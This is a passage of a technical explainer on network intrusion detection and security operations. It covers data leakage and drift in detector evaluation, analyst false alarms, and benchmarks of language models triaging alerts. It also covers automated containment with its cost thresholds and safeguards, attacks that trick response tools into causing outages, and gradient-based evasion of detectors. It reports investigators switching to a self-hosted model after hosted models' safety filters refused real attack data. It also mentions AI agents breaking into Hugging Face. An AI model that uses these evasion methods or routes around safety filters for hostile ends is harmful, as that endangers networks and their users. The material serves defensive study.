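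Leakage can also happen before training starts. Software often rescales each feature to between 0 and 1, and if it uses the highest and lowest values from the whole dataset, the training data carries information about the test set. Removing outliers from the whole dataset has a similar effect. Researchers may also try many thresholds on the test set and report the best one. A security operations centre can't do this, because it has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test data aside at the start and using a separate validation set to choose thresholds and other settings.

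They found at least partial leakage of this general kind, which they call data snooping, in 73% of the 30 papers. More than half also had problems with laboratory-only testing, unsuitable performance measures or unrealistic assumptions about attackers. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls on their list. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. But only four of the papers were about network intrusion detection, so the percentages are a better guide to security research in general than to this field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to anyone designing an experiment.

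Another pitfall on the list is failing to compare a system with a simpler method. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with one of Kitsune's own test recordings, in which the Mirai malware spreads through a network of three computers and nine household devices. They replaced Kitsune's 115 features with a count of packets in a sliding ten-second window, calculated the normal range from clean traffic, and flagged anything outside it. When each method wrongly flagged one benign packet in a thousand, the simpler method caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

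The recording made the task too easy. Packet volume changed sharply when the attack began, and all the benign activity seemed to stop at the same moment, which is unlikely on a real network. Arp and colleagues argue that success on this recording cannot justify using a neural network. They don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in the wild, or that Kitsune cannot catch other attacks.

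### Drift and the order of time

Even a clean test describes only the period its data comes from. Concept drift, which makes retraining necessary, can occur when attackers adopt new tools or employees adopt new software. Precision also depends on the proportion of attacks in the traffic, so it can fall when attacks become rarer, even if the detector treats each flow exactly as before.

Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, are a recent example. They open command shells, read stored credentials and create network tunnels, all of which resemble the early stages of an intrusion. According to a security vendor's figures in The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), alerts caused by employees' AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026, but still made up only 0.43% of the 16.9 million alerts the vendor reviewed. The vendor classified 94.1% of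 these AI-related alerts as noise and 0.02% as real attacks. Nobody outside the company can check these classifications, but it is plausible that coding agents cause many false alarms, because a detector trained in 2024 would have had few examples of a developer's laptop behaving this way for innocent reasons.

Randomly shuffling traffic before splitting it into training and test sets hides drift. If attackers start using a new tool in March and a researcher shuffles the whole year's traffic, some of the March flows go into training. The model can then easily detect other March flows in the test set. A detector running at the end of February would have had no such examples to learn from. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping, and they cite several studies that found it in research on malware detectors.

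The remedy is to train on earlier traffic and test on later traffic. The example company could train on January to June, then report separate results for July, August and each month after that. If recall fell from 95% in July to 80% in October, the SOC would know roughly how often to retrain. A single average over the whole period would hide the decline. The training labels must also have been available at the time, so the company shouldn't train a June model with a verdict that investigators reached in September.

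Moving a detector to another network can reduce its performance as much as the passage of time does. The random forest in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* scored well on its benchmark but did poorly in live laboratory sessions. YaTC dropped 24 points on malware traffic when Yu and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar machines. Neither test followed a detector for months in a working company, so the results show that the loss can be large, but not how large a loss a particular SOC should expect.

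Arp and colleagues measured a related loss with Android apps. They trained and tested a malware detector on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment using only apps from Google Play for both classes. Recall fell from 96% to 85%, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. In the mixed dataset, the Google Play store's web address was one of the strongest signs that an app was benign. The detector had partly learned where apps came from, just as a network detector may learn which addresses an attacker used in the laboratory.

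### What false alarms look like in a working SOC

Drift often appears to analysts as an alarm that nobody can explain. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one analyst describes a sudden surge in ICMP traffic, which machines use for error reports and connection tests. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, could not explain it either. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

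Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. Other interviewees said that many such alarms are "benign triggers", in which the tool works as designed but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old program needs it. Another rule looked for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database, and raised an alarm whenever one customer sold a drop-leaf table.

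This distinction between benign triggers and false alarms may help explain why Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. People who call benign triggers false will report far more false alarms than people who don't. The interviews are mainly evidence about older tools, since only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning.

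Yang, Chen and colleagues measure the problem in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using alert logs from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Between 2018 and 2022, the center's network monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a nine-person security operations team. Software handled some of the alerts automatically from 2020. About 49% of all alerts were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attacks. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.

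The SOC's precision therefore depends on what counts as an attack. It is at least 27% if failed attempts count, and 0.01% if only successful intrusions do. People wrote the rules that produced those alerts, so false alarms on this scale are not unique to machine learning. Network alerts also could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre is a poor model for many companies because it lets researchers connect from all over the world, which makes suspicious connections harder to pick out.

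Yang and colleagues know of no public benchmark that separates failed attacks and benign triggers from other traffic. A model trained on two labels, malicious and benign, cannot learn the distinctions that analysts spend much of their day making. A SOC could instead train a model on its own closed cases, but cases take time to close. At the supercomputing centre, investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average.

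Analysts' verdicts may also be wrong. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a SOC on real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. If the example company's analysts did equally well on all 10,989 daily alerts, they would correctly label about 822 real attacks but also label about 1,700 false alarms as attacks. Only a third of the "attack" labels in the next round of training data would be right. Twelve people are too few to establish a general error rate, and analysts may be better at dismissing false alarms than at recognising attacks. Still, when real attacks are this rare, even careful analysts can label more false alarms than real attacks as "attack" in a detector's training data.

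## How language models triage and investigate alerts

The example company gets 10,989 alerts a day, too many for people to investigate each one, but its AI analyst can do some of the work. In the stolen invoice case, a fixed rule joined the relevant records before the AI analyst read them. Many newer systems leave that job to the language model, which chooses what to search for and decides when it has enough evidence.

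### One investigation, step by step

A language model only produces text, so other software has to run its searches. That software gives the model the alert, some instructions and a list of available searches. When the model writes a search, the software runs it on the logs and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a verdict or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

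In the invoice case, the alert contains little more than two addresses, a time, the amount of data and the score of 0.93. The AI analyst first searches the sign-in log to find out who was using the workstation at 2:10. It gets a column name wrong and the database returns an error, so it looks up the column names and tries again. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, describe a similar run in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, worked out the layout of the logs as it went. It found the right answer, though by a longer route than the reference solution. Models with a higher share of error-free queries also tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.86).

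The corrected search returns the employee's account and an unfamiliar location. The AI analyst checks the account's sign-ins for the past month and finds none from that place and none at night. It then turns to the workstation's log. One record shows that process 4312 opened the connection, a second identifies the process as a file-transfer program, and a third shows that it read the invoices. All three are needed to establish what happened. In the attacks that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed in *APTInvestBench*, 70.1% of the attacker's actions likewise needed at least two records as proof.

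Finally, the AI analyst checks whether any other machine has contacted the outside server, and finds none. It recommends escalating the alert as a probable theft using a stolen password, and cites the records behind each claim. The night-shift analyst can open those records to check whether they support the verdict.

### Advising, closing and acting

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI analyst only gives a verdict on the alert, and a person decides what to do. A wrong verdict therefore does harm only if the person accepts it.

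A SOC can also let the AI analyst close alerts by itself and pass only the rest to people. This saves more time, but mistakes are harder to notice because people may never look at a closed alert again. Wrongly closing the invoice alert would let the thief continue, whereas wrongly escalating a harmless backup would only take someone a few minutes to check.

The SOC may also connect the model to response tools so that it can isolate the workstation or disable the account. Researchers often call any model with search tools an agent, but tools that read logs differ greatly in practice from tools that change systems. The benchmarks below test reading and judging, so they are poor evidence about whether a model should take containment actions.

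### The first benchmarks

ExCyTIn-Bench came mostly from researchers at Microsoft, who simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. They built a graph linking each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it involved, then had a language model write questions from pairs of alerts. The model under test starts with one alert and some details, and has to search the logs for a fact connected with the other alert in the pair. There are 589 test questions, and the model has up to 25 steps for each.

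A correct answer scores 1. A model that answers incorrectly can still earn partial credit for intermediate findings, with 0.4 for the last one before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. A model that reported the last two intermediate findings but gave the wrong answer would score 0.56. Because of this partial credit, a model with an average score of 0.6 may have answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

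In early results reported by SC Media, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with a score of 0.562. In Wu and colleagues' later table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Existing alerts helped a great deal. GPT-4o scored 0.213 with only the raw logs, 0.260 with both the logs and the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. The difference is probably exaggerated because the questions came from the alert tables, but an AI analyst is still likely to do worse on attacks that no detector has flagged.

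Microsoft (2025) says it uses the benchmark to evaluate AI features in its own security products, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders can repeat the tests because the code is public.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests two related skills with 609 questions about logs of malware running in a controlled environment and 588 about published reports on attackers. Each question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only for choosing all of them and no others. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, compared with less than 1% for random guessing, and 43–53% of the report questions. Older articles give lower malware scores, such as the 15–28% in Cyber Security News, because the original scoring code had a bug that a Microsoft team later found.

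These questions include the evidence, so CyberSOCEval cannot measure whether a model knows what to search for. The results also predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are weak evidence about the models a SOC could buy in late 2026.

### Scores of 2026 models

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested newer models on a public competition from Splunk, a company that makes log-search software. The competition has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each question is worth points, and using hints reduces them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points.

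But the competition dates from 2017, so models may have read its answers during training. To check this, Kassianik and colleagues also ran the models without tools. One version gave them only the question, and the other also gave them the answers to earlier questions that a competitor would have needed.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | Log searches and other tools |
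|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs. Fable 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 with the logs but could answer very little without them, so its result is better evidence of investigative skill. More searching did not guarantee a better score. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls in the whole run, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, made 4,450 and earned 73.0%.

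Models do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events without any guiding questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of those events on average. The test took place in April, before the release of the models in the table above.

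Wang and colleagues, at Zhongguancun Laboratory, set a task between these two extremes. The model gets three leads, one from a real attack and two from ordinary activity, and has to reconstruct what the attacker did. With all the logs available, the leads alone contained enough evidence for 16.4% of the attacker's provable actions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, searched further and found enough for 80.3%. Across eleven models and several levels of logging, the models found enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of these actions, but the records they cited in their reports proved only 25.0%.

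### When the model closes alerts alone

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of triage. The researchers, from two American universities and Google, replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and had a language model investigate 1,247 alerts and dismiss or escalate each one. Of these alerts, 225 came from an attack.

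The researchers tried five ways of organising the work, from a single pass with a few searches to several independent investigations followed by a vote. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. If the example company's AI analyst matched the best, it would close 400 of the 990 real alerts each day.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. In four of the five methods, the model dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong table or the wrong hour. Asking the model to review its own decision reduced its accuracy, because it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

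Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one part gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges that verdict independently of the first part's reasoning, and a judge decides between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A simple program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to write that program without seeing the labels, but it shows how little variety the test contained. The researchers had also designed AIDA after studying failures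 on the same alerts. Most of the attack alerts came from scanning, which a busy SOC might reasonably close as failed attempts. AIDA needs a test on other attacks before a SOC relies on its 3.1%.

### Time saved and verdicts that are right

Benchmarks leave out the people who use these tools. Deason and colleagues describe a 2024 thesis by Openime Oniagbi, who studied first-level triage in a laboratory. A language model made triage faster and less mentally demanding, and it worked better as an assistant than on its own. Faster triage doesn't mean that analysts reached the right verdict more often.

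Vendors' figures can have the opposite weakness, because vendors report how often a product is correct without explaining how they measured it. SecurityBrief quotes a figure of "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" for Simbian, a company that sells AI for security work. Accuracy is a poor guide here too, since a program that closed every alert at the example company would be right 91% of the time. A buyer should ask what share of real attacks the product closed, and who decided which alerts were real.

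In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was already triaging the company's security data, and the company discovered the intrusion by correlating the signals from that triage. Staff then ran other language models over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

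Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. This is the company's own estimate, and it gives no comparison group or count of errors in the analysis. The attackers had moved between several of its computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that getting a person's attention had been part of the problem, though the company doesn't say how long that took.

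The investigators first tried hosted commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Refusals were rarer in the Splunk competition, where they affected 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A SOC that plans to use a hosted model should therefore test it on real attack logs before an incident.

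### Errors that need no attacker

A language model can invent evidence, because it produces plausible text whether or not a log supports it. It may, for instance, describe a sign-in that never took place. Software can catch the crudest cases by rejecting citations to records that no search returned, as Wang and colleagues do. But a real record can still fail to prove the claim it is cited for. If the AI analyst cited only the record of process 4312 opening a connection, for example, nobody could tell from that record which program had sent the invoices.

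An AI analyst needs to know about the organisation it is defending. Suppose the accounts department sends three gigabytes of invoices to a new auditor every April. The traffic would look much like data theft, and the AI analyst could not tell the two apart unless someone had recorded the arrangement where it could search. It also has to know which logs are available. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a model found the record showing which program created a malicious file. When they repeated the investigation with only the logs from individual machines, the model searched a web log that was no longer available and never found that record, even though the record was still there.

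**Repeated runs can produce different verdicts.** Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a different first search can lead to a different conclusion. Providers also change their systems. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points in the Splunk competition in one run and 78.8% in a later one. The status of Kassianik and colleagues' account with OpenAI had changed between the runs, so they don't know why the scores differed.

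Runs of the same model often make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting among them can help. If their mistakes were unrelated, three runs that were each right 90% of the time would produce a correct majority 97% of the time. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, voting was among the methods that missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts.

**Verdicts that people accept unchecked.** If opening the cited records and checking a verdict takes five minutes, checking all of the example company's daily alerts would take 916 hours, or about 114 eight-hour shifts. Analysts would have to approve most verdicts after reading only the summary. In practice, the AI analyst would then be closing alerts alone, regardless of company policy, and its mistakes would enter the detector's training data as if a person had confirmed them.

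The company could instead give analysts a random sample of closed alerts each day without showing them the verdicts. If the AI analyst was closing 400 real alerts a day, a sample of 200 would contain about eight of them.

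## How automated response contains an intrusion, and how it can be misdirected

In the invoice case, the response tool acted only after the night-shift analyst had confirmed the theft. Letting the tool act without that check saves time, but a mistake can stop an employee, a department or the whole company from working.

### Common containing actions

The table describes five common actions. The times are rough and start from the decision to act.

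| Action | Permission it needs | Speed | How to undo it | What a mistake breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Add entries to a firewall's block list | Seconds | Delete the entry | Access for everyone who shares that address |
| Isolate a machine | Send commands to the machine's security software, or change its network settings | Seconds to minutes | Release the machine | All networked work on the machine, and for a server, the work of everyone who uses it |
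| End a session | Cancel an account's current sign-ins | Seconds, or up to an hour or so if a program doesn't recheck | The user signs in again | Unsaved work |
| Disable an account | Change accounts in the directory | Seconds to minutes | Re-enable the account | Everything the person does, and any scheduled job that uses the account |
| Change a firewall rule | Edit the firewall's configuration | Seconds | Restore the old rule | Any traffic that matches the rule, perhaps a whole department's |

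Ending the session would barely slow the invoice thief, who has the password and can sign in again. Disabling the account would work better, but it would also lock out the employee.

trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains that in Microsoft's Defender security products, "containing" a machine means that neighbouring machines block communication with it, while "isolating" it means that its own security software cuts it off. An intruder on a contained workstation could therefore still upload files to an outside server, because that traffic doesn't pass through the neighbours. Isolation would stop the upload unless the intruder had disabled the security software.

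The permissions used for an automated response can be much broader than the action requires. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, to disable an account in a Windows directory, Defender acts by default as the LocalSystem account of a domain controller, a server that stores the directory and checks sign-ins. LocalSystem has almost complete control of that server.

### Playbooks and confidence-based containment

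The simplest automated response is a playbook, a fixed list of steps that software follows when a particular alert arrives. For example, the company's playbook for malware on a workstation might be to isolate the machine, save a copy of its memory and open a case. Staff can read the playbook and know exactly what the software will do. But they have to keep the playbook up to date, and the software follows the same steps even if the machine is running the payroll.

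Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption combines alerts from machines, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and contains them. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of the detectors behind these actions at 99% or higher, measured on real customer data. It tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them in stages.

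If the example company had 200 containments a year at that precision, about two would be mistakes. However, the precision figure comes from the vendor, and an average over many customers may not hold for a company with unusual software. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 seconds, starting the response took 14 and isolating the machine took 12, so faster isolation commands would have saved very little time. In another case, Microsoft (2026) describes how Defender contained five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of sign-in and access attempts, which slowed the attacker considerably but did not end the attack. Both are success stories that the vendor chose to publish, so they show that automated containment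 can work but not how often it does.

### Defenders trained in simulated networks

Some researchers want software to learn which action to take. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. A program defending a network might lose points when an attacker takes over a server or when the program itself disconnects a machine that people are using. Training can take millions of attempts, so researchers usually do it in simulators.

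One of the best-known simulators is CybORG, created by Australian defence researchers. It became the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions that began in 2021. In the early rounds, defenders protected a small simulated network from an attacker they could never fully expel. Later rounds involved a swarm of drones and teams of defenders. A defender with a high score had mastered the simulator, which is much simpler than a real network.

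Simulators often leave out sign-in delays, actions that only partly work and the habits of ordinary users. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a success rate of only 66% when CybORG's creators moved trained programs from the simulator to a matching emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind of transfer in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator, then placed them in a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees. An automated attacker had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. The defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

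The researchers trained one defender with perfect alerts and another with occasional false and missing ones. They compared these with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in analysing logs. The table shows each approach's average score with simulated employees present, which includes the attacker's damage and the disruption the defender caused. Lower scores are better.

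| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker, total cost | Direct attacker, total cost | Direct attacker, cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Trained with imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 | 815 |

Doing nothing had a lower total cost than any automated defender against the direct attacker, which took the fastest route to one payroll server. The defender trained with perfect alerts suffered the least damage from that attacker, but its own actions accounted for 89% of its total cost. Training with imperfect alerts cut that total by more than half, which suggests that earlier simulators made the task too easy by leaving out false alarms.

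These results depend on how Nyberg and colleagues penalized outages. The defenders had no command for undoing an action, so a mistaken shutdown kept adding to the penalty until the two hours ended. Five people are too few to establish how well analysts do in general. The researchers consider their approach far from practical because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

Removing up to three machines from the network made no significant difference to how well Nyberg and colleagues' defenders performed, whereas many earlier defenders needed retraining whenever a machine joined or left. Every earlier test the team found that was run outside a simulator used a network of fewer than ten machines.

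Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer problem by training directly in an emulated network of eight machines. Their defender learns a model of how the network responds and practises mostly inside that model, so it needs fewer real actions. After three days of training, its losses were about half those of two standard methods given the same computing power. But both attackers in the test followed scripts and neither tried to exploit the defender's habits, so the test doesn't show what would happen in a working company, where an attacker could try this.

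### When to act without approval

A company can compare the expected cost of containing a machine with the cost of leaving it alone. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of a false containment, and M the cost of a missed intrusion. If the company contains the machine, it pays F only if there was no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Containing is cheaper when

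p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose wrongly isolating a workstation costs the example company $200 in lost work, and missing an intrusion costs it $50,000. The company should isolate the workstation if the probability of an intrusion is above the threshold of 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%, even if the alert is almost certainly false.

The threshold is different for the domain controller, the server that holds the company's account directory. If isolating it by mistake stops everyone from signing in and costs $500,000, and a missed intrusion costs $2 million, the threshold is 500,000 / (500,000 + 2,000,000), or 20%. A missed intrusion costs so much because an attacker who controls this server can reach almost everything else. *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in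 more than 78% of the human-operated attacks Microsoft had seen. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware.

The detector's score can be much higher than p, the probability that an alert is real. When attacks are rare, most flows that score as high as the invoice flow's 0.93 may still be benign. If 9% of the company's alerts are real, p for a typical alert is 9%, which is high enough to justify isolating a workstation but not the account server.

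M should include only the losses that containment can still prevent. In the invoice case, the flow record was complete only when the transfer ended, so isolating the workstation could have stopped whatever the thief did next, but not the loss of those three gigabytes.

The formula also leaves out the option of asking a person to check, because it only compares acting now with never acting. Suppose an analyst could review the workstation alert within half an hour, and an attacker would do $1,800 of extra damage during the wait. If the analyst judges correctly, M is $1,800, and the threshold for acting without approval rises to 200 / 2,000, or 10%. A typical alert at 9% falls below this threshold and should go to the analyst. When nobody is on duty, M returns to $50,000 and the software should act.

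Microsoft's 99% precision is far above all these thresholds. This caution can make sense for a vendor that doesn't know what an outage would cost each customer, especially if people review the incidents its software doesn't act on.

F is often hard to estimate. Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at the AI company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that an AI agent may correctly identify an anomaly but not know enough about the business to understand the consequences of acting. Engineers often have to delay even a sound fix while they check what depends on the system.

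F also rises as more machines go offline. The company gets 10,989 alerts a day, more than five per workstation, so with a threshold of 0.4% the tool could isolate nearly every workstation every day. One idle employee may cost $200, but 2,000 idle employees would cost far more than $400,000 if the company could no longer take orders. If F rose to $20,000 for each workstation after the first 200, the threshold would rise to 20,000 / 70,000, or 29%.

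### How attackers provoke containment

The formula assumes that an attacker wants to avoid containment. An attacker who wants an outage can instead imitate an attack so that the response tool causes the outage.

Suppose 30% of past alerts of a certain kind on the account server were real. The rule then isolates the server whenever such an alert arrives. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alert can cause a $500,000 outage every morning with a few packets. The 30% came from a time when nobody was triggering the alert on purpose, so it's no longer a good estimate of p.

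Better detection may not help, because the activity that triggers the alert may really be malicious. The formula counts F only when there is no attack, but isolating the account server stops everyone from signing in whether or not there is one. If the company counts F in both cases, it should act only when p × M is greater than F, which raises the server's threshold from 20% to 25%. If the attacker's only aim is to provoke isolation, there is no further intrusion to prevent, so M is zero and isolating the server is a mistake even if p is 100%.

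*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) demonstrated an early version of this problem. At the time, researchers were building systems to stop worms, programs that spread from machine to machine faster than people can respond. These systems found suspicious traffic, extracted a pattern from it and blocked anything that matched.

Chung and Mok attacked one of these systems, Autograph, by first getting it to classify their machines as scanners. The machines sent a few connection requests with combinations of markings that never appear in normal traffic. Most networks drop or reject such requests, so Autograph counted them as failed connections. The machines then sent pieces of an ordinary request for a university web page. Autograph treated the pieces as worm traffic and produced signatures that matched the request, so a firewall using those signatures would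 have blocked legitimate visitors. The attack needed only two machines and no access to the protected network.

One defence is to test each new signature against a store of normal traffic before using it. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and described two more advanced attacks that get past the check.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) applies the same idea to modern containment tools. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and used several of them to imitate a hands-on attacker. Defender's confidence rose high enough to trigger a response, and it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could use the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on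 the paper and advised customers to leave attack disruption switched on.

The test shows that a high confidence threshold is not enough to prevent an outage, because an attacker can supply the evidence needed to exceed it. But the laboratory had only 18 accounts, so the test can't show how easily an attacker could disable 2,000. The attacker also needed activity on several accounts, which is harder to arrange than sending packets from outside.

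Automated containment can also confuse defenders by accident. CSO Online describes an incident in spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender had made these changes, so they took them as signs that the attack was spreading and escalated the case to senior staff. An attacker could use such an emergency as a distraction.

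### Safeguards on automated response

One safeguard is a list of protected assets that the tool needs approval to contain, such as the account server, the payroll system and at least one emergency administrator account. If Enriquez's test network had excluded the domain administrator's account, someone could still have signed in to restore the others. However, the tool won't automatically contain an attacker who steals a protected account. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, machines and addresses but advises against it for a similar reason.

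More selective containment is a compromise. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that depends on a machine's role. For example, Defender could block the connections an attacker is using to spread ransomware from the account server while employees continue to sign in.

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period. If the company allowed 20 workstation isolations an hour, false alarms could cost at most $4,000 an hour. But an attacker could use up the limit with 20 decoys and then begin the real attack on another machine. When the tool reaches the limit, it should therefore stop and alert a person who can raise the limit. Administrator accounts need a much lower limit, since losing even a few could leave nobody able to respond.

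With automatic expiry, containment ends after a set time unless someone renews it. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Defender's automatic isolation of workstations works this way. Expiry limits the harm from a false alarm that everyone has forgotten. But it also reconnects a machine that is still infected, so the limit has to be long enough for someone to investigate.

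Rollback means undoing the action. In Defender, operators can re-enable an account or release a machine from a central list of actions. The list also helps them distinguish the tool's changes from the attacker's. The company should practise rollback with ordinary administrator accounts disabled, because an attacker who provokes containment may cause those to be disabled first. It should also check its other automation, because Microsoft warns that a script that regularly re-enables current employees' accounts could reactivate a stolen account during an attack.

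Staged action starts with the least disruptive step. The company could first run the tool for a month in a mode that only records what it would have done. Staff could then count the machines it would have isolated by mistake, and let it act on workstations before other machines.

The company can also stage its response to a single alert. If a workstation appears to be attacking the account server, the tool could first block traffic between the two. Suppose a false block costs $200 and a correct one prevents half of the $2 million loss. Blocking is worthwhile if the probability of a real attack exceeds 200 / 1,000,200, or 0.02%, so the tool can act on very weak evidence while a person decides whether to isolate the server. An attacker who provokes the block cuts off only one workstation from the server, and everyone else can still sign in.

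## Evading a detector by altering the traffic

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can alter the attack until the detector labels it benign. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The idea comes from image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that very small changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Network traffic is harder to alter than a picture, and researchers disagree about how much evasion threatens detectors outside the laboratory.

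### Finding a change that lowers the score

Let x be the list of features of a malicious flow, s(x) the detector's score and t the threshold for an alert. The attacker looks for the smallest change, δ, that brings the score below the threshold:

minimise the size of δ, subject to s(x + δ) < t

Many researchers instead set a limit, ε, on how much any feature may change, and look for the lowest detector score within that limit.

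The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowers a detector's score in one step. It uses the model's gradient, which shows how quickly the score changes as each feature changes, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose a neural network gave the stolen invoices their score of 0.93, against a threshold of 0.9, and used only two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its gradient is −0.5 for data received and +0.3 for duration. With ε at 0.05, FGSM raises data received and lowers duration by 0.05 each. The score falls by 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.04, to 0.89, and the detector raises no alert.

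Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of the single step FGSM takes. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. It usually finds a more effective change than FGSM does.

Both methods need the gradient, which an attacker can calculate only with a copy of the model. A random forest has no useful gradient, because its score stays level and then jumps when a feature crosses a cut-off. The attacker can instead calculate the change to the traffic using a substitute neural network and then try it on the forest, a method researchers call transfer.

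### Changing packets instead of numbers

In a feature-space attack, such as one using FGSM, the researcher edits the list of features directly. A real attacker sends packets, and the IDS calculates the features from them, so a traffic-space attack has to find real traffic that produces a low score. The receiving machine must still accept the packets, and they must still carry out the intended attack.

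Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set out this difference in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, which covers software as well as traffic. They call the main difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attacker who knows which features would fool the detector still has to find an object with those features, and there may not be one. Any real change also alters other features, which may raise the detector's score again.

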